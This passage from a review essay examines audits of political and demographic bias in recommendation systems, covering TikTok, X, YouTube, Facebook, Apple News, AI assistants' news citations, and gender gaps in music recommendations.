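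The difference could easily matter, because officials' videos may attract opponents and journalists as well as supporters, while an influencer's videos may attract mainly fans. If TikTok recommends what similar viewers watched, an account trained on Democratic officials would then get more attacks on Democrats, even if the algorithm treated both parties alike. Democrats also held the presidency throughout the study, and critics of a government may post more videos than its defenders.

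A survey of 1,008 TikTok users found that Republicans were more likely to report a growing amount of content from their own side. This agrees with the audit but adds little support, because respondents were looking back after a Republican victory and their mood could have affected what they noticed.

### Comments under the same video

A smaller audit in April 2025 found a more even split in TikTok's recommendations. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) trained 20 accounts by searching for partisan channels and watching their videos. They matched the channels by size and type, with one presidential candidate, two cable news channels, one independent outlet and one influencer on each side. Left-leaning accounts then got 45% left-leaning videos and 5% right-leaning ones, while right-leaning accounts got 41% right-leaning videos and 6% left-leaning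 ones.

These figures come from only 17 accounts with about 60 videos each, and the researchers dropped three other accounts whose feeds weren't partisan enough. They can't overturn a study with hundreds of accounts, but they fit the possibility that the Republican advantage in 2024 came partly from the choice of training channels or from the election campaign.

Yan and Wu focused on comments, comparing what the 17 accounts and five untrained ones saw under 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 election. All the accounts saw almost the same top comments, but on more than a quarter of the videos, the order differed noticeably more between political groups than within them. Order matters because a screen shows only five or six comments at a time.

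It is less clear whether the order favoured the user's own side. The researchers could examine this closely for only five videos, all from the public affairs channel C-SPAN. On some videos, right-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning comments near the top. Left-leaning comments were more common near the top for left-leaning accounts in some cases and for right-leaning accounts in others.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

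The best-known evidence that feed algorithms don't change political attitudes comes from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related studies found that like-minded sources were common on Facebook and that reshared posts amplified political news, but neither had a detectable effect on attitudes.

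Critics mainly object that Meta was a partner in the research, so the work was only as independent as the company allowed, and that a platform can change its algorithm during a study. Bagchi and colleagues made the second argument about the Meta research in a 2024 letter to *Science*, which Gauthier and colleagues cite. If Meta's ranking was unusual around the election, the experiment's comparison between that ranking and a chronological feed may not apply at other times.

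The experiment on X adds a third objection. The researchers also found no effect on political opinions when they switched the algorithm off, and if they had tested only that, they would have concluded that X's algorithm had no effect. The Meta experiments therefore can't rule out that Facebook's algorithm influenced people when they first started using it. But this isn't evidence that it did, since nobody has tested the effect of switching the algorithm on at Facebook.

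In studies that paid people to leave Facebook, leaving in 2018 reduced polarisation. Leaving before the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving removed friends, groups and arguments along with the algorithm, so these studies provide little evidence about ranking itself.

### YouTube audits that disagree

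The team that found a Republican skew on TikTok had earlier found a left-leaning skew on YouTube. Their study, *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023), used simulated users with six political outlooks, from far left to far right. The opposite results make it less likely that the team's general approach always produces a right-wing skew, although the TikTok study used its own training channels.

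Another 2023 audit of YouTube, *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, suggests the opposite, a right-wing bias. Its very right-wing sock puppets got more content matching their views than any other group, and even its moderate ones got more right-leaning than left-leaning videos. These accounts always played the next recommended video, so the study measured where recommendations lead when users never choose videos themselves. It isn't safe to conclude that YouTube favors either side until someone runs both audit designs on the same accounts at the same time.

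Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared real YouTube viewers with bots that had the same viewing history and found that users' own choices mattered more than recommendations. Bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content on average than the real people did. This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube pushes most people towards extremes, but it doesn't show whether the recommendations lean left or right.

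Recommendations may also have little effect on opinions in the short run. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) describes experiments in which people chose videos about gun policy or the minimum wage from either slanted or balanced recommendations. The slanted recommendations had limited polarising effects. A brief experiment can't test whether people gradually change which channels or accounts they follow, which is how X's algorithm seems to have had its lasting influence.

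### Which causes the studies can exclude

The studies differ in baseline, date and platform, and each design rules out some causes of a partisan gap.

| Study | Platform and date | Baseline | Cause it can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Twitter, 2020 | Random users with a chronological feed | Different kinds of people choosing each feed |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | The same person's chronological feed | Differences between users |
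| Morosini and colleagues | X, 2024 | The same account's chronological feed | Differences between users |
| Prama and colleagues | X, 2025 | All posts by politicians | One party posting more |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | TikTok, 2024 | Accounts trained on the other party | Different viewing habits and simple popularity |

None of these studies can distinguish a deliberate political preference from a ranker that has learned which posts get reactions, because both could produce the same feed. Efstratiou and colleagues came closest, finding that the right's advantage on Twitter in early 2023 disappeared when they controlled for posting style, verification and Musk's attention. That favours learning from reactions as the explanation for that period but doesn't prove it.

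The studies also can't fully exclude supply, since outsiders can't see which strangers' posts X considered for each feed.

The evidence about X is also getting old. The most recent of these feeds date from January 2025, a year before X introduced its new prediction model and well before it changed how it counts replies. Therefore, the direction of X's political amplification in late 2026 is unknown.

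## Which sources news aggregators and AI assistants show

Parts of a news aggregator are often the same for every reader, which makes them easier to audit than the feeds of X or TikTok. An auditor can record the front page once and know what millions of people could see. The main questions are how much of the page goes to a few publishers, how those publishers lean politically, whether local outlets appear, and whether different readers see different news.

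### Editors and algorithms

Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Auditing News Curation Systems*, compared two sections of Apple News, which comes with every iPhone. Editors chose the Top Stories, and an algorithm chose the Trending Stories. The researchers collected both in the United States for 62 days in spring 2019. Diakopoulos published further figures in CJR's *Apple News is excluding local newsrooms from its coveted traffic bump* (2019).

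| | Top Stories (editors) | Trending Stories (algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories collected | 1,268 | 3,144 |
| Outlets | 87 | 83 |
| Share of the most frequent outlet | 9.8% | 16.1% |
| Share of the top three outlets | 23.7% | 45.2% |
| Share of the top ten outlets | 55.7% | 74.8% |
| Evenness (1 = every outlet appears equally often) | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The algorithm concentrated exposure on fewer outlets than the editors did. It also favoured celebrities and sensational stories, while the editors picked more stories about subjects such as health and immigration.

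At the Norwegian online newspaper VG, the algorithm spread exposure more evenly than the editors did. *Empowering Editors* (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, 2024) analysed what more than 50,000 readers saw on VG's front page in June 2023, looking only at 272 subscriber-only articles on lighter subjects. The Gini coefficient of exposure was 0.83 for the editors' choices and 0.46 for the algorithm's. The variety of topics was nearly the same.

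Personalisation is the most likely reason for the difference. VG's algorithm chose different articles for different readers, so its choices covered more of the pool, while Apple's algorithm made one popularity-driven list for everyone. VG's algorithm also couldn't pick articles that editors had already placed, which may have pushed it towards less popular ones. The two studies also measured different things, and a site can spread exposure over many articles that all come from one publisher.

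*Apple News Bias Analysis, 2025* (Weinzierl and Mastrine, 2025) provides more recent data on Apple's editors. It is an audit by AllSides, a company that rates the political bias of news outlets. Weinzierl and Mastrine recorded the app at 10 a.m. each day for two weeks in October 2025. They list 65 Top Stories for the first eleven days. *The Wall Street Journal* supplied 11 of these (17%), and the top three outlets supplied 23 (35%). Both shares are well above those of 2019, though eleven mornings are too few to establish a trend.

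### Local outlets

Local and regional papers made up 20 of the 87 outlets in Apple News's Top Stories in 2019 but supplied only 8.3% of the articles, and half of those came from the *Los Angeles Times*. No local or regional paper appeared in Trending Stories. Diakopoulos describes a case in which *The Oregonian* was the first to report that a judge in Oregon had blocked a rule on abortion referrals. Apple News featured a later article by *The Hill*, a national outlet, which linked to *The Oregonian*'s story. *The Oregonian* had not published its story in Apple's format, so part of the local papers' disadvantage may arise before any editor chooses stories.

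The share looks similar in the 2025 list, where five of the 65 Top Stories (8%) came from local or regional outlets: the *Los Angeles Times*, *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, the *San Francisco Chronicle*, the *Louisiana Illuminator* and *Texas Monthly*. But the *Inquirer*'s article was about electric bikes and the *Chronicle*'s was about an anti-ageing supplement, so more exposure for local papers does not necessarily give readers more local news.

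A single national list can't give each reader much local news. With about six Top Stories a day and 50 states, readers would see a story about their own state roughly once every eight days, even if every story were local and the states took turns. To show them local news more often, an aggregator has to vary its stories by location. Bandy and Diakopoulos moved a simulated iPhone between the 50 state capitals to test whether Trending Stories did this, and got the same list everywhere.

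### Left, centre and right

AllSides rates outlets on a five-point scale from left to right, mainly using reviews by a politically mixed panel and surveys in which Americans judge articles without knowing the source. The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative watchdog, uses these ratings for its counts. *60 to 1* (Moon, 2026) gives MRC's totals for a year of Apple News and Google News.

| Count | Articles | Left | Centre | Right | Unrated |
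|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides, Apple News, 2023 | 252 | 53% | 25% | 1% | 21% |
| AllSides, Apple News, October 2025 | 166 | 50% | 23% | 2% | 24% |
| MRC, Apple News, 12 months to late 2026 | 6,849 | 71% | 28% | 1% | Left out |
| MRC, Google News, 12 months to late 2026 | 6,317 | 68% | 28% | 4% | Left out |

MRC's figure for the left on Apple News is much higher than AllSides', mostly because AllSides' count includes unrated outlets. Without them, the left's share in AllSides' 2025 count would be about 66%.

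AllSides has found a similar lean at Google News. According to Straight Arrow News' *Google disputes report it shielded Abdul El-Sayed from critical news stories*, 73% of Google News' top articles in 2025 came from left-leaning outlets and 1% from right-leaning ones, and the left-leaning share had risen every year since 2022. These figures don't support MRC's claim that Apple and Google shielded a particular candidate during an election, and the article treats the claim and the figures separately.

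Academic audits of Google's search results and its Top Stories box have produced similar findings. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reviews several from 2018 to 2023 and describes results that concentrated on a few popular outlets, leaned somewhat left and rarely included low-credibility sites.

Right-leaning outlets may appear less often in Apple News's Trending Stories section than they once did. In 2019, the section's top three outlets, CNN, Fox News and *People*, together supplied 45% of its stories. In October 2025, Fox News supplied three of the section's 84 articles. AllSides treats Trending Stories as now chosen by editors, so Apple may have replaced the algorithm, but readers' tastes or Fox's own publishing could also have changed.

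### The dispute over Apple News

Regulators took up complaints about Apple News in February 2026. MRC had recorded its top 20 stories every morning in January. Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources* reported that 440 of the 620 stories came from left-leaning outlets and none from right-leaning ones. In a letter to Apple, Senator Blackburn's office attributed the count to a report published on 4 February by MRC's Heather Moon.

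Accounts of these figures soon differed. Fox Business described the other 180 stories as coming from centrist outlets, while Senator Blackburn's office (2026) called those outlets "centrist or unaffiliated". The White House wrote that Apple had promoted 620 stories from left-leaning organisations, overstating the number by 180.

On 11 February, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sent a warning letter to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. The FTC enforces consumer protection law, and the letter lists three ways in which favouring articles for their politics might break it:

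- The practice contradicts the service's own terms.
- It goes against what consumers reasonably expect, so that failing to disclose it is a material omission.
- It causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh.

Fortune (2026) reported that Ferguson also said the FTC is not the "speech police". Tech Policy Press argues that there is a double standard, because the FTC was relying on one group's research into media bias while other groups could be investigated for such research.

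MRC's count does not directly measure any of the three grounds. The first depends on Apple's terms. *Apple News’ political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure* (Tani, 2026) notes that these terms don't promise any particular results. The second requires evidence of what users expect, which a survey could provide, and the third requires evidence of harm.

Apple did not immediately answer reporters' questions about the letter. In a statement quoted by The Post Millennial, it said the app offers more than 3,000 publications, including Fox News, the *New York Post* and the *Washington Examiner*, and that users can follow or block any of them. This is a weak reply to a complaint about the top of the app. Weinzierl and Mastrine quote an Apple support page according to which blocking doesn't work in Top Stories or other groups that editors curate. The app can also offer a publication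 without showing it to users who haven't looked for it.

Two days after the letter, a right-leaning story appeared in MRC's count for the first time in 99 days. *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026), published on MRC's site NewsBusters, reports eight such stories in February, or 1.5% of rated stories. Seven were from Fox News, and MRC counted one of these twice because it stayed up for two days. The timing suggests that Apple reacted, and Tani describes an earlier case in Britain, where Apple admitted the *Daily Mail* to the app after the paper complained to regulators. But so few stories could also result from ordinary variation in the news.

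The change did not grow much. MRC counted 81 right-leaning stories over the full 12 months. If that period includes all 99 days without a right-leaning story, such stories have made up about 1.6% of the total since then. On 30 November, MRC's president asked the FTC to investigate further (Cornelio, 2026, *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News*).

### How well does the count hold up?

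MRC has an obvious interest in the result, but it did not rate the outlets itself. AllSides has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells bias audits and runs its own balanced news feed, though its methods give it no clear reason to favour either side. A different rater found a lean in the same direction. In *Apple News*, written for the website Media Bias/Fact Check, Van Zandt (2021) found that most stories came from sources he rated left of centre.

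The size of the gap depends more on the ratings. AllSides rates the news pages of *The Wall Street Journal* as centre, but Tani objects that the paper's opinion pages, which Apple News features heavily, are clearly on the right. The paper supplied 54 of January's 620 stories. Counting all of them as right-wing would raise the right's share from zero to 9%, but the left would still have 71%. Using Ad Fontes Media's ratings would probably reduce the left's share, because Ad Fontes tends to place left-wing outlets nearer the centre.

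Rating outlets instead of articles also makes the count a poor measure of political content. In AllSides' 2025 list, CNN's report on the Nobel Prize in medicine counts as left-leaning. In February, MRC counted a Fox News story about colon cancer as right-leaning. Neither article would have shown a reader either side's political arguments. The count does measure how exposure is divided between groups of publishers, who gain readers and revenue from a health story as much as from a political one.

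Tani also objects that Apple News looks different to each user. Parts of the app do adapt to the user, and MRC's list of the top 20 may include some of them, since AllSides found only about six Top Stories and six Trending Stories each morning. But AllSides used only those two sections, which don't adapt to the user, so personalisation can't explain why none of its 82 Top Stories came from a right-leaning outlet.

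The baseline is harder to settle. MRC's headline ratio of 60 to 1 implies that left and right should have about equal shares, but whether they should depends on what a news service is for. AppleInsider instead suggests using the articles available in the app as the baseline, and argues that right-leaning outlets publish much less there than others do.

A short calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose editors picked 620 stories at random from a pool in which a share p came from right-leaning outlets. The chance of picking none is (1 − p)⁶²⁰:

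| Right-leaning share of the pool | Expected right-leaning stories | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | 4% |
| 1% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 31 | Less than one in a trillion |

Low supply alone would explain January's result only if right-leaning outlets supplied well under 1% of suitable articles. That is hard to believe, because the app carries Fox News and the *New York Post*. The calculation assumes that each choice is independent, but editors return to outlets they know and may keep a story up for days. Even so, the editors almost certainly did not choose articles in proportion to what was available.

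MRC has also compared the sources aggregators promote with the sites readers visit. NewsBusters' *92 to 16* reports that right-leaning outlets among the most visited American news sites had over 414 million visits in April 2026, but that Fox News was the only one of them among the 50 sources that four large news apps promoted most. Visits are a reasonable baseline, although they partly result from earlier promotion, since aggregators send publishers many of their readers.

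The right therefore gets less exposure on Apple News than its share of available articles or of readers would suggest. The counts can't show why. Apple says its editors vet stories for quality and accuracy, and AppleInsider argues that Fox News was publishing inflammatory stories at the time. Editors might be applying a fair standard that fewer right-leaning articles meet, applying it unevenly, or choosing outlets they read themselves. Showing editors the same articles with the publishers' names removed would help distinguish these explanations.

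### Do readers get different news?

Bandy and Diakopoulos tested Trending Stories for personalisation by paying people to take screenshots at the same moment. In 74 of 83 usable screenshots, every headline also appeared on a control phone with no user history. The other nine each had one extra headline, which had been on the control phone's previous list. Apple was therefore showing everyone the same stories, apart from short delays and any sources that a user had blocked.

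The earlier audits of Google also found little difference between the results shown to users who typed the same query. But people with different politics type different queries, so they get different results. Audits that send identical queries from many accounts don't measure this difference.

Apps that do personalise carry over their readers' habits. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, analysed six months of records from about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews, covering every story in their feeds and whether they opened it. Some people consistently chose more negative news than others, and the algorithm's feeds reflected these differences. One reader can therefore get a more negative account of the same week than another reader of the same app. The study is observational, so it provides better evidence that feeds reflect people's earlier choices than that they change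 people's later ones.

Services also have more data about some readers than others. The Austrian newspaper *Die Presse* began personalising its recommendations in October 2020, and *What Drives Readership?* (Lacic, Fadljevic and colleagues, 2021) covers the first two weeks. The system used everything subscribers had read on the site, but only the current visit for anonymous readers. Anonymous readers produced 89% of the traffic.

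On the first day, when everyone still got a list of the most popular articles, anonymous readers' attention was much more concentrated on a few articles than subscribers'. By the last day, anonymous readers' attention had become less concentrated, which closed most of the gap, while subscribers' was about as concentrated as before. Lacic and colleagues conclude that personalisation can reduce the dominance of popular articles among anonymous readers.

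I doubt that two weeks of data can support this. The study had no control group, and during that period a national lockdown announcement and a terror attack in Vienna both drew readers to the same few articles. A difference between one day before and one day after could easily come from changes in the news.

Many readers also never saw the recommendations. They appeared on screen in 27% of cases on desktop computers and 18% on phones, where readers had to scroll further. Phones accounted for 77% of anonymous readers' traffic. Readers who saw a recommendation clicked on it 11% of the time on desktops and 13% on phones. Together, these rates imply that readers clicked on only 2 or 3% of the recommendations the system produced, which seems too few to have reshaped what anonymous readers read overall. As in Park's audit of a mobile news app, readers found most of what they read in other ways.

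### What AI assistants cite

AI assistants and AI search answer a question directly and cite a few sources, so a publisher that isn't cited gets almost no exposure from that answer. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compares these citations with visits to news websites. For each country, it calculates the concentration index that Park used, the sum of squared shares, but for outlets and in percentages.

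For example, if four outlets get 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a country's visits, the index is 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000. If they get 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% of an assistant's citations, the index for citations is 4,250, or 1.42 times as high. The table gives the median of this ratio across countries for five systems, first for single outlets and then with each owner's outlets combined.

| System | By outlet | By owner |
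|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

Each of the five systems concentrated exposure more than readers' own visits did in 67% to 86% of countries. The most cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries, so the systems weren't just exaggerating the lead of the most popular site.

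The systems also agreed with one another more than popularity would predict. A system's ranking of outlets typically correlated at 0.51 with the ranking by visits. If visits were all that two systems had in common, their rankings would correlate at about 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26, but they correlated at 0.65. Some outlets must therefore have advantages across several systems that their popularity doesn't explain. This may be because their pages are easier for software to find and read.

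Part of the concentration may be an artefact of small numbers. With shares written as fractions, so that the index runs from 0 to 1, drawing n citations at random in exact proportion to visits gives an expected index of

H + (1 − H) / n

where H is the index for visits. If H is 0.17 and a country's outlets get only 20 citations, the expected index is 0.21, which is 1.24 times as high without any favouritism. With 200 citations the ratio falls to 1.02. Carragher accepts that some extra concentration may be unavoidable because AI systems cite few sources. The problem could account for much of Grok's result in countries with few citations, but it's unlikely to explain a ratio of 2.08.

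Carragher also estimates that if all of Google's ordinary search traffic went through AI Overviews and readers followed the citations, the concentration of US news ownership would rise by 33%. That compares with 10% from the October 2026 merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. The 33% figure is more an upper bound than a forecast, because people click on only about one AI citation in twenty. A cited outlet gets some exposure from being named in the answer, but little of the income a visit usually brings.

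Contracts may soon influence these shares too. On 30 November 2026, Apple announced commercial partnerships with publishers whose reporting will inform answers from its assistant, Siri AI. Voorhees's *Siri AI Is Getting Better at the News* lists the Associated Press, CNN, *The Guardian* and the conservative outlet Newsmax among the partners. If Siri AI draws mainly on partners, a publisher's exposure will depend on negotiations that auditors can't observe from the answers.

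### Asking in another language

The language of a question can change which sources an assistant cites. For this part of the study, Carragher used questions from AI Search Arena, a site where people compare AI search systems. About 40% of the questions were not in English. For questions in a country's own language, 16.7% of citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% for questions in English. Questions in Mandarin drew 2.5 times as many citations to Chinese state media as questions in English, and questions in Russian drew 5.3 times as many to Russian state media.

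Whether the systems favour state media depends on the baseline. When people in a country asked in its own language, state-controlled outlets' share of exposure was 1.01 times their share of visits, while the ratio for commercial outlets of similar size was only 0.61. State media therefore had an advantage of about 65% over commercial rivals (1.01 / 0.61), but almost none relative to their own popularity.

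The result also may not generalize, because Russia and China account for most of the difference between languages. When Carragher gave each of ten countries equal weight, the typical state-controlled share was 2.7 times the share expected from visits, but the confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 9.9. The data are therefore compatible with state-controlled sources being either strongly over-represented or strongly under-represented.

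People who write in Mandarin may also ask about different subjects than people who write in English. Researchers could isolate the effect of language by asking each assistant the same questions in several languages. If the sources still differed, a Russian speaker and an English speaker could ask the same assistant about the same event and get answers based on different governments' accounts.

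## Sex, race and age in ordinary recommendations

Recommendations of songs, films and videos can have two kinds of demographic gap. A music service may predict women's tastes less accurately than men's, which is a gap in quality between user groups. It may also give women musicians less exposure than men, which is a gap between source groups.

### Are the recommendations equally good?

Researchers usually measure a recommender's quality by hiding part of each person's history, generating recommendations from the rest, and counting how many of the hidden items they include. In *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) used this method to compare demographic groups in music and film data. Accuracy differed between groups in both datasets, but larger groups did not always get better recommendations.

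In *Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain*, Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues (2021) measured the gap between men and women on Last.fm, a service that logs what people listen to. Men were 78% of the users. The score below covers the top ten recommendations, runs from 0 to 1 and weights positions logarithmically. In a second run, the researchers duplicated women's histories in the training data until there were as many as men's.

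| Recommender | Men's score | Women's score | Women relative to men | After duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 0.378 | 0.315 | −17% | −16% |
| ItemKNN | 0.313 | 0.259 | −17% | −18% |
| ALS | 0.251 | 0.205 | −18% | −18% |
| MultiVAE | 0.197 | 0.173 | −12% | −12% |
| BPR | 0.129 | 0.117 | −9% | −6% |
| Most popular tracks for everyone | 0.045 | 0.049 | +9% | +16% |

With SLIM, the most accurate of the six algorithms, an average of about 3.5 of a man's ten recommendations were among his hidden tracks, compared with 3.0 of a woman's. Few listeners would notice a difference of half a track in one list, but it adds up because a service makes such lists every day.

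Melchiorre and colleagues conclude that more accurate algorithms are less fair because they improve results most for the majority. The absolute gap between groups is larger for these algorithms, but partly because their scores are higher overall; doubling everyone's score would double the gap. As a proportion of the scores, SLIM's gap is no larger than that of ALS, which is much less accurate.

Duplicating women's histories hardly narrowed the gap, so women's small weight in training is not the main cause. But the copies add no new information about what women like, so the recommenders might still serve women better if they could learn from as many different women as men.

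Mainstream taste is unlikely to explain the gap. Recommending popular tracks worked slightly better for women than for men, and Melchiorre and colleagues infer that women listened to slightly more popular music. Popular tracks are easier to predict, so this should have improved women's recommendations.

For age, *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) repeated the 2018 analysis with the same number of users in each age bracket. Accuracy fell steadily with age. Bracket size can't explain this decline, but a shortage of similar users could. If a dataset has few older people, a bracket of 500 users might cover ages 20 to 22 among the young and 50 to 80 among the old, and the recommender would have little data from people close in age to a 70-year-old user.

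The best predictors of accuracy in that study were how much people used the service and how popular their tastes were. A group that listens less may therefore get worse recommendations even if the software treats every record alike. Its members may also listen less because the recommendations are poor, as in the feedback loop that drives small groups away.

Some recommenders also apply the majority's tastes to everyone. In a film study by Lin and colleagues, which Melchiorre and colleagues review, recommenders based on similar users or films strengthened all users' preference for the kind of film that men, the larger group, preferred. Two other algorithms weakened that preference.

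### Changing the age, sex or place that X sees

In the experiment on X by Morosini and colleagues, the AI agents kept the same persona while the traits shown on their accounts changed. The researchers measured the algorithm's lift, which is the share of a kind of post in the algorithmic feed minus its share in the chronological feed.

Across all personas, the researchers estimated 18 average effects, one for each combination of three traits and six kinds of post. Only two were statistically significant. Displaying an older age raised the lift of toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and displaying a more urban location lowered the lift of polarising posts by 1.6 points. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 18 tests, and neither effect remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Sex had no significant average effect on any kind of post, although the interval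 for political posts runs from −1.5 to +3.3 points, so a modest effect is possible.

An average near zero can hide large effects that cancel out. Suppose replacing a woman's name with a man's raises the political lift by three points for a progressive student and lowers it by three for a conservative pensioner. The average effect is zero, but the student gets 30 more political posts in every 1,000 and the pensioner gets 30 fewer.

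Morosini and colleagues therefore estimated each effect separately for the 14 personas, which gives 252 estimates (14 personas × 3 comparisons × 6 kinds of post). Of these, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 13 expected by chance. This count is only a rough guide, because the kinds of post overlap and each persona's three comparisons share one control group. Joint tests give stronger evidence. For each of the six kinds of post, they rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero.

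X therefore probably responds to at least some of these traits, but the results don't establish that it treats the same change differently for different people. The personas did not all move between the same two places, so if X shows more left-leaning posts to people in one state than in another, location effects will differ between personas even if X ignores everything else about them. The test for sex is cleaner. Some personas switched from a man's name to a woman's and others the reverse, which could also produce effects with opposite signs, but the average estimate accounts for direction and still did not show an effect.

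Each combination of persona and displayed trait had only about 15 accounts, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. Its results are a good reason not to infer equal treatment from a small average difference, but they are too weak to identify which users X treats differently.

A declared age may matter more on video platforms. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites an audit of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram by Eltaher and colleagues, in which accounts registered as 13-year-olds were shown harmful content more often and sooner than older accounts were. If the accounts behaved identically, the platforms must have been responding to the declared age.

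*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform reproduced poorly and that their findings soon went out of date. A comparison of young men's and young women's feeds would face the same problem. It would need one set of accounts with identical viewing habits, to test whether the platform responds to the user's sex, and another set that copies the viewing of real young men and women, to show how far their feeds differ in practice.

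### Women musicians: supply, listening and ranking

A music system that recommends few female artists may be copying an existing imbalance or adding to it. Researchers can check which by comparing women's share at each stage. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) did this in *Break the Loop* with Last.fm data and the ALS algorithm, counting only solo artists whose sex they could look up.

| Stage | Women's share |
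|---|---|
| Artists in the data | 23.3% |
| What users listened to | 25.3% |
| What ALS recommended | 25.4% |

On this measure, the algorithm added almost nothing to the gap, but it made the gap in ranking much wider. The first woman in a user's list appeared on average in place 7.8 and the first man in place 1.6, compared with 4.3 and 1.3 in random recommendations. Ferraro and colleagues conclude that exposure is not balanced.

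However, differences between listeners could produce these figures without any list ranking women below men. Suppose that three-quarters of listeners get lists with 10% women, the rest get lists with 70% women, and every list is in random order. Women then make up 25% of recommendations overall. The first woman appears on average at position 10 for the first group and position 1.4 for the second, which gives 7.9 overall. The first man appears on average at position 1.7. Both averages are close to the published figures.

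The first man appeared later in the ALS recommendations than in a random order, whereas he would have appeared earlier if ALS pushed women down in every list. Differences in listeners' tastes must therefore explain at least part of the gap, for example because some people listen mostly to metal and others mostly to pop. Comparing the positions of women and men within the same list would show whether ranking adds to the gap.

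Whether 25% is fair is a moral judgement. In their monograph, Ekstrand and colleagues use "fairness" for such judgements and "bias" for a measurable departure from a target. ALS had almost no bias in women's overall share relative to past listening, but a large bias relative to the population. Ferraro and colleagues interviewed nine musicians, seven of them men. All nine thought that platforms should promote women, but most opposed steering listeners towards particular genres. Several wanted equal shares, and some wanted the change to be gradual so that listeners wouldn't resent it.

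The researchers then simulated a gradual change by moving every man down a fixed number of places and retraining the system 20 times. A shift of seven places raised women's share by almost two percentage points and reduced accuracy by 4.9%. A shift of 20 places raised the share by more than six points and reduced accuracy by 15%. The simulated users played everything in their top ten, so real listeners would probably change more slowly. The accuracy figures may also exaggerate the loss, since they are based on past listening and don't count new artists the listener would have enjoyed.

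### What Spotify's streams add

Data from a working service show the same direction of change in women's overall share. *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming*, by Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer, two of whom worked for Spotify, analysed 30 days of Spotify streams from April 2020. Women and mixed-gender groups received 21.75% of the streams that users chose for themselves and 23.55% of those from editors' or algorithms' playlists, which is about 8% higher in relative terms.

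Playlists could produce this result without favouring women over similar men if they included more pop than people choose for themselves. About 40% of pop streams included a woman, compared with about 5% of rap and hip-hop streams. In an earlier study of Spotify, reviewed by Epps-Darling and colleagues, Aguiar and colleagues found too little evidence to blame the platform for women's low share and suggested that supply might be responsible.

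To examine supply directly, Epps-Darling and colleagues had a team label 1,330 creators at six levels of popularity. Women, non-binary artists and mixed groups were more common among beginners than at the middle levels, and solo women were also more common among superstars than at the middle levels. Women may find it harder than men to move up from the bottom. But the data cover a single point in time, and the same pattern would appear if more women had started making music recently.

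The USC Annenberg Inclusion Initiative's *Popular Music Still Shuts Out Women as Artists, Songwriters & Producers* (March 2026) reports that women's participation in popular music did not grow in 2025. A recommender that exposed women's work in proportion to their participation would not increase their exposure either.

Recommendations might still change what people choose. Among 200,000 American users, those who heard more music by women in recommended playlists also chose more of it. Epps-Darling and colleagues don't treat this as causal, because a playlist based on a user's taste will resemble their other listening. Spotify could test for an effect by randomly varying women's share of some playlists and tracking what listeners then search for.

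### Authors, science videos and minorities

Algorithms trained on the same data can differ in how they treat creators. *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018) found that common recommenders differed in the mix of men and women they recommended and in how closely that mix followed each reader's own books. Epps-Darling and colleagues add that most of these recommenders reflected readers' habits, much more strongly when trained on behaviour such as clicks than on ratings. A reader of mostly male authors would then keep getting mostly male authors, even if she had no preference about an author's sex.

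Audiences may be less divided by gender than creators are. In *The Gender Gap in Science Communication on TikTok and YouTube* (2025), women wrote 41.6% of the comments on female science communicators' TikTok videos and 39.6% of those on men's, a trivial difference. The difference was larger on YouTube. These figures cover only people who commented, not everyone who saw the videos.

Much less of this evidence concerns race. The Last.fm data used by Melchiorre and colleagues include users' sex, age and country, but not their race, and the artist data used by Ferraro and colleagues add only the artists' sex. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases* cites work on suggested connections by Karimi, Stoica and others in which minorities got too few recommendations. But minorities gained exposure in some of the simulations described earlier, so such models can't show what happens to Black or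 Asian creators on a particular platform.

### Telling a language model who the user is

A conventional recommender may never receive a user's sex or nationality, but people often mention such traits to a chatbot. To test whether this changes the recommendations, researchers give a language model the same request with and without the trait and compare the two lists. For example, Rampisela gave a model a listener's artists and play counts, with or without the listener's sex, age and country, and asked for ten more artists.

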